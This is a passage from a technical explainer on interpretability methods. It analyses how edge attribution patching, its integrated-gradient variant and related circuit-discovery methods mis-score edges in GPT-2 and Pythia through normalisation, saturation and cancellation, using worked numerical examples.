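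Some researchers deliberately leave out the rescaling. Removing a component tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, so the next normalisation amplifies the remaining components and partly makes up for the loss. Edin and colleagues treat this as another form of self-repair and exclude it from GIM's scores by freezing the normalisation denominator. These scores estimate what a component contributes before the others compensate, which isn't the patching effect of one edge.

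*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures the effect of this rescaling in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. It disables the circuit's main name-moving heads and scores the remaining heads to find their backups. The score separated backup heads from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Holding the denominators at their original values raised this to 0.983. Rescaling had also increased the contributions of unrelated heads, but it did not cause the backup heads to take over.

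### How the error differs between methods

For EAP, the size of the error depends on how much of the receiving node's input an edge carries. A patch one tenth as long as the residual stream can rotate the stream by at most about 6 degrees, which limits the error at that normalisation step to about 6 per cent of the patch. Most edges in GPT-2 small come from one head among many, so their errors should usually be small.

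Early edges are the exception, because they can carry much or all of the input to a component. The heads in the first layer receive only the embedding, so patching any of the 36 edges into their queries, keys and values replaces the entire input wherever a token differs between the prompts. The output of the first MLP is also a large part of the early stream, and Nanda found that attribution patching estimated its effect badly. Nanda's other explanation is that this MLP works as an extension of the embedding, and so has no reason to behave linearly between two words. The embedding and the first MLP are the source of 853 of the 32,491 edges, or just under 3 per cent. The risk is lower for those of their edges that go to later layers, where the two outputs make up less of the stream.

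EAP-IG reduces the error for these large patches. As the input moves between the two prompts, the stream turns, and the direction in which the gradient is zero turns with it. When the stream makes a quarter turn from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the real output changes by (−1, 1), but EAP predicts a change of (0, 1), an error of 1. If the stream changes linearly with the blend of the two prompts, EAP-IG with five steps predicts (−0.89, 1.09), an error of 0.14.

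For a small edge, the same averaging can increase the error. Suppose the whole stream still changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between the prompts, but the edge carries only a tenth of the difference, (−0.1, 0.1). Patching that edge alone moves the stream to (0.9, 0.1) and changes the output by (−0.006, 0.110). EAP predicts (0, 0.1), with an error of 0.012. EAP-IG predicts (−0.089, 0.109), with an error of 0.083. It averages gradients from streams that the single patch never produces, so its estimate of the change in the first coordinate is about fifteen times too large.

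The two methods can therefore both underestimate the effect of edges that replace most of a node's input, though the error is much smaller in EAP-IG. On small edges their errors can have opposite signs, so normalisation may cause the methods to disagree. Methods that freeze the denominator share a different error, which occurs on patches that change the norm of the residual stream. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains on MLP outputs with such a method, but the method also changes several other gradient rules, so the gains are weak evidence about the effect of freezing alone.

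Activation patching and ACDC recompute the normalisation in every test, so they make no linearisation error here, but their results still include the compensation from rescaling. As ACDC removes more edges, the residual stream also moves further from its clean direction, so a late test measures an edge against a stream that may already point in a very different direction.

### Comparing lengths and angles

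The activations that EAP stores are enough to find the edges at risk. For an edge from u to v, let n be the clean input of v and n′ = n + z′ᵤ − zᵤ the input after the patch. If the model uses LayerNorm, we first subtract from each vector the mean of its entries. At each token position, we compute the ratio of lengths r = |n′|/|n| and the cosine c between n and n′.

This takes little work, because all the heads in a layer normalise the same residual stream. In GPT-2 small, 2,041 pairs of a source and a normalised input cover all 32,491 edges. It's best to leave the first token out of any average over positions. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 medium, the norm of the first token's residual stream is nearly ten times that of other tokens.

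If the vector's length stays the same, the ordinary gradient's error divided by the real change in the normalised vector equals the sine of half the angle between the vectors before and after the change. This relative error is 7 per cent at a cosine of 0.99, 22 per cent at 0.9 and 50 per cent at 0.5. If the length changes too, the toy formulas give the error for both kinds of gradient and show which is more accurate for that edge.

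One can also adapt the softmax repair to suspect edges by computing the normalised input exactly before and after the patch, then multiplying the difference by the gradient of L with respect to the normalised input. If the result differs greatly from the EAP score, normalisation at v has distorted the EAP score.

Neither check covers the normalisation steps after v, where the change depends on how v responds. Testing those steps requires actually patching the edge, recording the residual stream before each later layer, and comparing its length and direction with the clean run. This takes one run per edge, so it is practical only for a short list, such as early edges that both circuits omit despite a low cosine at v.

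## Errors from paths whose effects cancel

If a component's output affects the metric through several paths whose effects have opposite signs, a small approximation error on one path can remove nearly all of the score and hide an edge.

A component's direct effect is the change in the metric when its corrupted output reaches the final output only along the residual stream, while every later head and MLP keeps its clean output. Its indirect effect is the rest of the patching effect, which passes through those later components. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching produces false negatives mainly when attention is saturated or when the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

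Suppose that the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the patching effect is 0.10. The direct route crosses only the final normalisation, and the gradient estimates its effect correctly. The indirect route crosses softmaxes and MLPs, and the gradient overestimates the size of its effect by 10 per cent, giving −0.99. The estimated total is therefore 0.01. The 10 per cent error in the indirect effect causes a 90 per cent error in the total because the indirect effect is nine times as large as the total.

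Underestimating the indirect effect by 10 per cent gives a total of 0.19, almost twice the true value. Overestimating it by 20 per cent gives −0.08, which has the wrong sign but barely affects a ranking by absolute value. A severe false negative therefore occurs only when the two estimates almost exactly cancel, and a slight change to the prompt can prevent that.

### The gradient as a sum over paths

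A component's effect usually has many more than two parts. If x is the residual stream entering a layer, x + f(x) leaves it, where f(x) is what the layer's heads and MLP add. The derivative of the output is therefore 1 + J, where 1 stands for the identity, which passes the stream on unchanged, and J is the derivative of f. For two successive layers, the chain rule gives

(1 + J₂)(1 + J₁) = 1 + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

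The four terms are the four possible paths: past both layers, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. For any number of layers, the gradient at a node is

∇L = Σₛ ∇Lₛ

where s runs over all subsets of the later layers and ∇Lₛ is the gradient along the path through exactly the layers in s. The empty subset is the direct path. A node in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 11 layers after it, so its gradient is the sum of 2,048 terms, even without counting the heads within a layer separately. Attribution patching multiplies this sum by the change in activation and reports one number, which can be small because every term is small or because large terms cancel.

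### Dropping one layer at a time

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, disturbs the cancellation by removing some of the terms. For a model with N layers, it works as follows:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store the change in activation δ for every node.
2. Choose a layer i and compute the gradient on the clean run with the gradient of that layer's contribution to the residual stream set to zero. This removes every path through layer i.
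3. Multiply δ by this modified gradient, ∇L⁽ⁱ⁾, and take the absolute value.
4. Repeat for every layer, add up the results and divide by N − 1.

score = 1/(N − 1) · Σᵢ |δ · ∇L⁽ⁱ⁾|

The divisor is N − 1 because dropping the node's own layer always gives zero. The method averages this score across prompt pairs when there are several.

If the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them, dropping that layer leaves the direct effect, 1.00. Dropping the node's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten leaves the original estimate of 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10, ten times the ordinary estimate. It equals the true effect only by coincidence. With 36 layers, as in Pythia-12B, the same calculation gives 0.038. GradDrop therefore moves a hidden node up the ranking but does not estimate the size of its effect.

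The method needs one extra backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of (N + 1)/2 passes. It can't lower a node's score by much if few layers affect that score. If five of 36 layers matter to a node, 30 of the 36 terms equal the ordinary estimate, so the score is at least 30/35, or 86 per cent, of that estimate.

GradDrop fails when the remaining paths still cancel whichever layer is dropped. Suppose the estimate is 1.00 for the direct path, −1.00 through layer A alone, −1.00 through layer B alone and 1.00 through both. These sum to zero, and dropping either layer leaves 1.00 − 1.00, so the score is zero even if the true effect isn't. Kramár and colleagues consider such arrangements possible but unlikely. A simpler case also follows from the formula. If two heads in the same layer carry effects of 1.00 and −0.99, dropping the layer removes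 both, so neither effect shows up in the score.

GradDrop can also produce false positives. If a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −1.00 truly cancel, the patching effect is zero, but GradDrop gives the node a score of 0.09 in the 12-layer model. This is an error by the standard of activation patching, though the node may still interest a researcher, for instance if backup components make its patching effect small.

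### Three neurons in Pythia-12B

The evidence for GradDrop comes mainly from MLP neurons. Kramár and colleagues compared ranks in Pythia-12B as they did for attention nodes, but treated each neuron at each token position as a node. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the largest false negatives.

To test whether cancellation had caused these misses, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that indirect effects offset most of the direct effect. In the invented example, the ratio is 10. For the three most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect and 0 among all neurons, because neurons at earlier token positions can't directly affect the final prediction.

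The first two ratios fit the explanation well. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, overestimating the indirect effect by 23 per cent in the first case, or 9 per cent in the second, would bring the estimate to zero. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths, which wouldn't appear in this ratio. All three neurons come from a single prompt pair, and the researchers picked them because GradDrop had corrected their estimates, so they are weak evidence about the misses that remained.

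GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs. They used the 120 IOI pairs and another 100 in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an". Near-cancellation tended to depend on the prompts, so a node with a tiny estimate on one pair could still get a large estimate on others. They recommend GradDrop for single prompt pairs, but ordinary attribution patching for neurons on larger sets.

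Averaging doesn't remove every error, however. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. Components' errors were consistently biased away from zero, and correlated strongly between two sets of prompts. The paper didn't separate cancellation from other causes, but averaging wouldn't remove the error from a cancellation that recurred in this way.

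### Why separate edges don't solve the problem

Kramár and colleagues do not use GradDrop in their proposed method for edges. They reason that if the paths leaving a node v cancel, a researcher can identify them because each edge out of v has its own score. GradDrop would also multiply the work of combining activation differences with gradients by up to (N + 1)/2, or 6.5 in GPT-2 small.

This reasoning covers the edges out of v, but not the edges into it. The EAP score for the edge from u to v uses the gradient at the input of v, and by the chain rule

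∇ᵥL = Jᵥᵀ Σₛ ∇Lₛ

where Jᵥ is the derivative of v's output with respect to its input, and s now runs over the subsets of layers after v (plus the MLP in v's own layer, if v is a head in GPT-2). Choosing an edge fixes the step from u to v. It doesn't separate the paths that follow.

In a small graph with the earlier numbers, node v sends its output directly to the final output, with an effect of 1.00, and to a later node w, with a true effect of −0.90 and an estimated effect of −0.99. Node v is linear, and u is the only source of its input that changes between the prompts. EAP then gives absolute scores of 1.00 to the edge from v to the output, 0.99 to the edge from v to w, and 0.01 to the edge from u to v. A ranking by absolute score keeps the two edges out of v and discards the one into it, although patching that edge changes the metric by 0.10. The greedy search has the same problem. It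 reaches v easily, but the edge from u to v scores only 0.01, so the circuit may lose everything upstream of v.

In GPT-2 small, only the 313 edges into the last MLP and the final output are free of this problem, because a single path leads from each of those endpoints to the metric. The other 99 per cent of edges end at nodes with at least two paths to the metric.

EAP-IG averages several gradients, each of which is a sum over the same paths. If averaging halved the error in the indirect effect, from 10 to 5 per cent, the score for the edge from u to v would rise from 0.01 to 0.055, about half the true effect of 0.10. Both methods would then underestimate the edge's effect, and with a cut-off between 0.055 and 0.10, both would leave it out.

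Zhang and Wang object that such repairs are only local. This objection applies more to the softmax step of AtP* than to GradDrop, which alters the gradient through each later layer in turn. But GradDrop doesn't correct the downstream error either. It only makes the error less likely to hide a node.

### Opposite signs on different prompts

Cancellation can also occur when a method combines scores from different prompts. An edge may strengthen the behaviour on some prompts and weaken it on others. If the method averages the signed scores before taking the absolute value, the edge's final score can be near zero even when every individual score is exact.

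Kramár and colleagues measured how often true effects cancel in this way with a cancellation ratio, where Iₚ is the effect of patching a node on prompt pair p:

1 − |Σₚ Iₚ| / Σₚ |Iₚ|

The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For effects of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.8, it is 0.84. They found frequent cancellation across the IOI prompts in several sizes of Pythia, so they take the absolute value of the estimate on each prompt pair before averaging. They didn't measure how many false negatives this avoids.

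Whether to take absolute values before or after averaging scores across prompts depends on the question. An edge with effects of 1 and −1 on alternate prompts has no average effect on the metric, so a signed average of zero is correct for the task as a whole, but misleading about whether the model uses the edge at all. Averaging absolute values keeps such edges, but it also inflates the scores of edges whose scores fluctuate around zero because of noise.

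The KL divergence partly avoids the choice. It is lowest for the unaltered model, so removing one edge cannot lower it on any prompt, whichever way the edge influences the answer. This is guaranteed only in ACDC's first test, because later removals can lower the divergence on some prompts and raise it on others.

### Opposite signs at different token positions

For each prompt, EAP scores every edge at each token position. The usual implementation sums these signed scores over positions and then averages over prompts, according to *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which proposes a version that keeps the positions separate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also sums component scores over positions, for both EAP and EAP-IG. Positive and negative scores can cancel in this sum, so both methods can miss an edge however accurate the gradients are.

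In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another. Its scores sum to 0, so it ranks below edges with totals of 4 and 2. To test how much this matters in practice, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI in two ways that differed only in whether scores at different positions could cancel. For one ranking, they summed absolute scores over all positions and prompts. For the other, they summed signed scores over the positions of each prompt, then summed the absolute values of those totals over prompts.

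The lists of the top 1 per cent of edges differed by 17.1 per cent, or about 56 of 325 edges in a graph of 32,491. As a control, the researchers applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data, and those lists differed by 3.9 per cent. The rank correlation was 0.760, against 0.985 in the control. The lists of the top 10 per cent of edges differed by 12.1 per cent, against 2.3 per cent in the control.

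Adding absolute values instead creates another bias, because it favours edges with small effects at many positions over edges with a large effect at one. Haklay and colleagues compared ranking edges by the sum of their absolute scores with ranking them by their largest absolute score at any position. The top 1 per cent of edges differed by 17.5 per cent between the two rankings, compared with 3.6 per cent in the control.

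Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives each edge a separate score at each position. It also scores the connections between positions inside an attention head. For these, it patches one query, key or value, recomputes the head's output with the exact softmax, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. Because prompts vary in length, a schema divides each one into spans by role, such as the subject of the sentence. A language model can write and apply the schema.

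On the year-completion task in GPT-2 small, PEAP matched the faithfulness of position-blind EAP with orders of magnitude fewer edges. At high faithfulness, its circuits were also much smaller on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender bias test in Llama-3-8B. These gains can't all come from avoiding cancellation. A position-blind circuit has to include each edge at every position, which inflates its size, and PEAP's exact softmax is a separate improvement. PEAP still adds signed scores within each span and averages them over prompts, so some cancellation can remain.

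Makou and colleagues found less cancellation on their copying task. Across five Pythia models, adding signed EAP-IG scores over positions cancelled 7 to 13 per cent of the total absolute score. Their clean and corrupted prompts differed at only five positions, and the final one held 64 to 74 per cent of the total, which left little to cancel. Haklay and colleagues changed all the names in their IOI prompts, so the scores could spread over more of the sentence. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because losing a small share of the total score can still displace many edges near a cut-off.

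| Method | How it combines token positions | How it combines prompts |
|---|---|---|
| EAP and EAP-IG, as usually implemented | Adds signed scores | Averages signed scores, then ranks by absolute value |
| AtP* | Treats each position as a separate node | Averages absolute scores |
| PEAP | Adds signed scores within a span and keeps spans separate | Averages signed scores |
| ACDC | Replaces the edge at all positions in one test | Averages the KL divergence |

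ACDC can omit the same edges as EAP and EAP-IG, but for a different reason. If an edge has opposite effects at two positions, replacing it at both may leave the output almost unchanged, in which case ACDC removes it. All three results would then be correct about removing the edge at every position at once, but they wouldn't show that the edge is inactive at each position.

The available remedies have had little testing beyond the original papers. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a library of thirteen discovery algorithms, lists EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC as stable after tests on four model families. It classes its versions of GradDrop and PEAP as research methods, validated only on IOI in GPT-2.

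Detecting cancellation over positions or prompts takes no extra runs of the model. It only requires keeping the separate products before adding them and computing the cancellation ratio for each edge. For a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, that means keeping 487,365 numbers per prompt pair. An edge with a large sum of absolute scores and a ratio near 1 is a candidate for patching at one position, or on one group of prompts, at a time. Cancellation between paths instead shows up as large scores of opposite sign on the edges out of a node and very small scores on the edges into it.

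## What integrated gradients corrects and what it leaves

In the saturated attention example, patching one edge into a key reduced the head's attention by 0.880, but the clean gradient gave an estimate of 0.0034. The five-step average that Hanna and colleagues chose corrects most of this error. If the relative logit changes evenly from 8 to −2, it is 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 at the five blended inputs. The slopes of the sigmoid at these points are 0.250, 0.105, 0.0177, 0.0025 and 0.0003, which average 0.0751. Multiplying this average by the change of 10 gives an estimate of 0.751, which is 15 per cent too low, whereas the clean gradient's estimate was 260 times too small.

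Two thirds of the 0.751 comes from the input at logit 0, so the estimate depends on at least one step landing where the curve is steep. A patch that took the logit from 20 to −20 would put the five steps at −12, −4, 4, 12 and 20, and the average would give an estimated loss of 0.283 when the true loss is almost exactly 1. More steps reduce this error. With fifty steps, the estimate in the first example rises to 0.870.

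The error also depends on where each gradient is taken. EAP-IG divides the path into equal segments and takes each gradient at the clean end of its segment, which makes the estimate too low when the steep part is near the corrupted prompt. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoints instead, which makes the error shrink with the square of the number of steps without extra computation. In the example, the midpoints are −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the estimate is 0.892.

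The same averaging lets EAP-IG use KL divergence, whose gradient is zero on the clean run. Suppose the divergence is s², where s runs from 0 on the clean prompt to 1 on the corrupted one. EAP evaluates the slope, 2s, only at s = 0, so it predicts no change for any edge. EAP-IG averages the slope over five inputs, at s = 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and gets 0.8, which is close to the true change of 1.

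### Two procedures with one name

All these calculations vary one quantity along a curve while everything else stays fixed. This is one way to integrate gradients, but EAP-IG uses a different one.

The first procedure moves only the edge of interest. It takes the edge's value from clean to corrupted in small steps, leaves the rest of the input to v clean, and adds up the gradients on the way:

∫₀¹ δ · ∇L(zᵤ + tδ) dt = L(zᵤ + δ) − L(zᵤ)

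The right-hand side is exactly the patching effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Zhang and Wang use this procedure on attention heads as an accuracy baseline for their second-order correction. The procedure is a poor way to find circuits because it takes several forward and backward passes per edge to approximate what one forward pass with a real patch would measure.

EAP-IG blends the whole input, so every other component changes too, which is why it can score all the edges at once. But Zhang and Wang point out that the resulting scores mix each edge's effect with its interactions with the other edges, so they measure a different quantity from the edge's effect alone.

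The simplest case is a metric f = ab, where a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one. Patching a alone changes f from 1 to 0, so its effect is −1. The gradient of f with respect to a is b, which is 1 on the clean prompt, so EAP also gives −1. The first procedure gives −1 too, because it moves a alone and b stays at 1. In EAP-IG, b falls together with a. At the five blends b is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the score is −0.6. With fifty steps it is −0.51. Extra steps take the score further from the patching effect because the integral that EAP-IG approximates is −0.5.

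Attention heads contain such products because they multiply attention weights by values. Let the metric be the weight on one position times the value there. On the clean prompt, the value is 1 and the weight is 0.9997, as before. On the corrupted prompt, the relative logit is −2 and the value is 0. One edge goes into the key and another into the value.

| Score (fall in the metric) | Edge into the key | Edge into the value |
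|---|---|---|
| Real patching of that edge | 0.880 | 1.000 |
| EAP | 0.0034 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 0.210 | 0.872 |
| EAP-IG with unlimited steps | 0.212 | 0.787 |

The edge into the key now scores 0.210, down from the 0.751 that the five-step average gave when the value stayed fixed. The sigmoid is steep only near the corrupted prompt, where the value has almost disappeared, so changes in attention hardly affect the metric. EAP-IG still improves on EAP by a factor of about 60 for this edge, but it misses three quarters of the patching effect. It also scores the edge into the value less accurately than EAP, which had scored it correctly.

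Moving everything together can help with redundancy. If f = a + b − ab, either a or b alone keeps f at 1, so patching only a has no effect, and the clean gradient is also zero. EAP-IG gives −0.4 with five steps and tends to −0.5, because the blends weaken b, and f then depends on a. EAP-IG may therefore give a high score to a backup component that scores zero under EAP and under real patching of single edges. In the limit, it gives the product and the redundant pair the same score, so a researcher can't tell from the score which of the two the model uses.

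The blend can also make EAP-IG underestimate an edge that EAP scores correctly. With f = a(2b − 1) and the same two prompts, patching a again has an effect of −1, and EAP gives −1. Increasing a raises f when b is 1 and lowers it when b is 0, so the gradient changes sign along the path and mostly cancels in the average. EAP-IG gives −0.2 with five steps, and its score tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

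With KL divergence, the joint movement changes the scale of the scores. Suppose an edge contributes a tenth of the total shift s. Patching it alone produces a divergence of 0.1² = 0.01. EAP-IG multiplies the edge's share by the average slope over the whole shift, which gives 0.1 with unlimited steps. A cut-off chosen for real patching effects would keep the wrong number of edges if applied to these scores.

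The name EAP-IG also covers several computations. Hanna and colleagues blend the token embeddings. Zhang and colleagues write the formula with a blend of the source node's activation, and Seth and colleagues with a blend at the receiving node. In their 2024 paper, Hanna and colleagues compared their version with two others. Marks and colleagues had blended activations one layer at a time, which takes m forward passes per layer and gave circuits of about the same quality. Miller and colleagues had blended the outputs of all nodes at once, which gave worse circuits on every task except IOI. Before comparing two circuits labelled EAP-IG, it's worth checking in the code which activations each implementation blends.

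### Why the scores of inner edges don't add up

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the scores of all the inputs add up to the change in the output between the two prompts. In the product example, the scores of a and b tend to −0.5 each and add up to −1, which is the change in f from clean to corrupted. The two patching effects add up to −2, so no complete method can produce scores equal to them here.

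Seth and colleagues state that EAP-IG satisfies completeness. This is true at the input embeddings but not in general for edges further inside the model. The embeddings move in a straight line at constant speed, because the method constructs the path that way. An inner activation a(t), where t is the share of the clean prompt in the blend, has passed through softmaxes, normalisation and MLPs, and may change a great deal in one part of the path and hardly at all in another. By the chain rule, its contribution to the change in L is

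∫₀¹ ∇L · (da/dt) dt

EAP-IG replaces da/dt with the total change in a at every step. It therefore gives gradients along the path equal weight, whether the activation is barely changing or changing quickly at that point.

In GPT-2 small, completeness does hold for the 445 edges out of the embedding node. Their scores should add up to the difference in L between the two prompts, apart from error due to the finite number of steps. Comparing the two numbers takes almost no extra computation and helps check whether five steps are enough, but it can't detect errors from interactions or from uneven movement further inside the model.

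*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) corrects the weights with a method called CEAP, which multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation actually moves in that step. This gives a quantity known as conductance. The paper proves that conductance ranks edges correctly when the metric is a sum of separate branches. If patching one branch changes the metric more than patching another, it gets the larger absolute score, which integrated gradients doesn't guarantee.

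In an invented example, EAP-IG ranks two branches in the wrong order. Branch 1 has activation y = t³, where t goes from 0 to 1 along the path, and adds y² to the metric. Its activation is only an eighth of its clean value halfway along the path. Branch 2's activation rises evenly from 0 to 1, and the branch adds 0.8 times that activation. Patching lowers the metric by 1 for branch 1 and by 0.8 for branch 2. EAP-IG scores branch 2 at 0.8 but branch 1 at only 0.72 with five steps and 0.5 in the limit, so it ranks branch 2 first. Conductance tends to 1 for branch 1 and 0.8 for branch 2, which matches the patching effects.

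Wu and colleagues tested whether the better weights make circuits more repeatable. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and ran each method on every set, using four GPT-2 and Pythia models and three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped across prompt sets at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. But CEAP doesn't solve the problem of interactions. For f = ab, both activations already move evenly, so conductance also tends to −0.5.

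### How close the scores come to real patching

Hanna and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 small on six tasks and compared the real effects with the scores from EAP and EAP-IG. The tasks were IOI, completing a span of years, gender bias in pronouns, naming a country's capital, subject–verb agreement, and naming the category of a thing.

EAP-IG's errors were slightly smaller than EAP's on most tasks, but the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores did correlate better with the patching effects, with a Pearson correlation that was above 0.8 and higher than EAP's on every task. Both results can hold because correlation ignores overall scale. If EAP-IG halved every effect, as it does in the product example, its errors would be large but the correlation would still be perfect.

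By Kendall correlation, however, EAP-IG's ranking of edges matched the ranking from real patching significantly less well than EAP's did. Kendall correlation measures how often two rankings put a pair of edges in the same order, and most pairs have no bearing on the circuit. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and only 0.3 per cent of them include one of the top 50. Among the top-ranked edges, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG shared more with real patching than EAP did, but in general only within about the first 50.

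One explanation is that blending the whole input corrects a few large false negatives but adds interaction errors to many small scores. This fits the example of a small edge before layer normalisation, where averaging made the error several times larger. Hanna and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

A few corrected edges can still make a large difference to the circuit. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, the search returned heads with no incoming edges, and removing these left an empty circuit. EAP had missed the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, which the other methods scored highly and a faithful circuit needs. A single gradient is least reliable for early edges like this one. On the capitals task, EAP-IG circuits scored at least 0.2 higher on faithfulness than EAP circuits at every size.

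On IOI, EAP-IG helped much less. With logit difference as the metric, circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8. The same greedy search built all the circuits, so the difference came from the scores. Both EAP and EAP-IG therefore made errors that lowered faithfulness on the task researchers use most often to test these methods. The comparison doesn't show how many of those errors were on the same edges.

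Three steps were enough on the three tasks that Hanna and colleagues checked, although integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 to come within 5 per cent of the integral. They suggest two reasons: a faithful circuit may not require an accurate integral, and matched prompts may produce activations that are close together.

They also tried a simpler baseline that averages the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts. EAP-IG with five steps beat it only on subject–verb agreement. EAP-IG with two steps did worse than the baseline, probably because its inputs are 50 and 100 per cent clean and never include the fully corrupted prompt.

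Given how well this baseline did, saturation at one end was probably a more common problem on these six tasks than saturation at both ends. In the attention example, when the logit goes from 8 to −2, the average of the two endpoint gradients is 0.527, a reasonable estimate. When the logit goes from 8 to −8, the curve is flat at both ends and the average is only 0.0054, while five-step averaging gives 0.947 and the true loss is 0.999. If most of the important edges were flat at both ends, the baseline should have failed on more than one task.

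### Changing the path

EAP-GP rests on the opposite concern. Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a straight path wastes steps in flat regions at both ends, as it did for the IOI edge they examined. Their method replaces the path and keeps the rest of the EAP-IG formula:

1. Start from the clean activations.
2. Compute how the squared distance between the model's current output and its output on the corrupted prompt changes with the activations.
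3. Move one unit of length in the direction that reduces this distance fastest.
4. Repeat for k steps, average the gradients of L at the points visited, and multiply by the usual activation difference.

The path therefore follows the directions in which the output responds. It may still stay in the flat region of a particular softmax, since the output may respond mainly to other components. The path's length depends on the number of steps, so it may not end at the corrupted prompt, and the scores can then lose completeness even at the embeddings.

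In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, EAP-GP improved faithfulness on all six tasks from Hanna and colleagues. With about 812 edges of GPT-2 small, its IOI circuit recovered 80.1 per cent of the behaviour, compared with 62.4 per cent for EAP-IG and 56.9 per cent for EAP. The gain was smaller on tasks where EAP-IG already did well, such as year completion (99.8 per cent against 97.6). EAP-GP took 233 seconds on IOI, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP. More than five steps sometimes reduced faithfulness, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to unstable gradient directions near the corrupted prompt.

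A later pilot found the reverse. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, needed a discovery method for two versions of GPT-2 small, one further trained normally and one trained adversarially. On IOI, the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size was −0.97 and −0.70 for EAP-GP, but 0.87 and 0.60 for EAP-IG. A negative area means many circuits performed worse than the fully corrupted model. EAP-IG stayed ahead when Elimadi built the circuits with a search that keeps them connected, so disconnected edges did not cause the gap.

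The pilot isn't a replication. No public implementation of EAP-GP existed, so Elimadi wrote one from the description, using a single shared path for all edges. Elimadi couldn't rule out a bug and drew no general conclusion about the method. Elimadi also computed the area over a logarithmic scale of circuit size, and about a third of that scale covers circuits smaller than any Zhang and colleagues tested. For the IOI prompts, Elimadi swapped the two names, whereas Zhang and colleagues replaced one with a third name.

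Seth and colleagues include EAP-GP among the stable methods in their library, but report that it needs about twice as much compute as EAP-IG, not five times, so implementations may vary. Until someone compares EAP-GP's scores with real patching edge by edge, its higher faithfulness on IOI is weak evidence that the individual scores are more accurate.

### When agreement between EAP and EAP-IG is weak evidence

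EAP and EAP-IG differ only in where they take the gradient. They have the following in common:

- Both multiply the gradient by the same activation difference, z′ᵤ − zᵤ, from the same pair of prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP and both forms of EAP-IG, with and without KL divergence, need an aligned corrupted prompt. If a node's output is the same on both prompts, every edge out of it scores exactly zero in both methods.
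- Both use one gradient for all the edges into a given input, so if they agree in leaving out the 144 edges into a last-layer query, that is closer to one observation than to 144.
- Both usually add signed scores over token positions and average them over prompts, so opposite effects cancel in both.
- One of the five gradients in EAP-IG is the EAP gradient. With the same metric, a fifth of every EAP-IG score is therefore the EAP score.

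The last point is the clean input, whose gradient EAP also uses, so some agreement between EAP and EAP-IG is built in. Even if the five gradients gave unrelated scores of similar size, the clean score would have a correlation of 0.45 with the average of all five. An edge with an EAP score of 2.0 would get 0.4 from EAP-IG if the other four gradients were zero, which could be enough to keep it in both circuits. Averaging only the gradients from the blends that are 20 to 80 per cent clean removes this effect and shows whether the edge still ranks highly. This check needs no extra passes because the model has already run on these inputs, but the two scores still share the activation difference.

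Agreement between the two methods is weakest as evidence that an edge doesn't matter. Both can miss an edge into a query or key when the softmax is steep only over a short stretch of the path, or when the value has faded before the path reaches the steep part. They can also miss an edge into a node whose outgoing paths cancel. When both methods keep an edge, their agreement is more informative if a single gradient was likely to fail there, as with early edges that replace most of a node's input. Where the model is nearly linear between the prompts, both methods are accurate and so agree, but agreement alone can't show that the model is nearly linear.

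EAP and EAP-IG scores differ where other components change the effect of an edge, as in the examples with b. A high EAP-IG score with a low EAP score may mean saturation, which actually patching the edge would confirm. It may also mean redundancy, in which case patching the edge alone would show no effect. A high EAP score with a low EAP-IG score can occur when the edge's effect changes sign along the path.

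Changing the backward pass reduces agreement much further. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG with RelP, which uses the same activation difference but replaces the gradient with a relevance signal. On the same examples, the two methods' component scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the shared components divided by all the components in either circuit, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. So the choice of backward rule affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. These numbers don't show which method is more accurate, but they make it hard to treat a high overlap between EAP and EAP-IG, which share a backward rule, as independent confirmation.

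## What ACDC shares with the gradient methods

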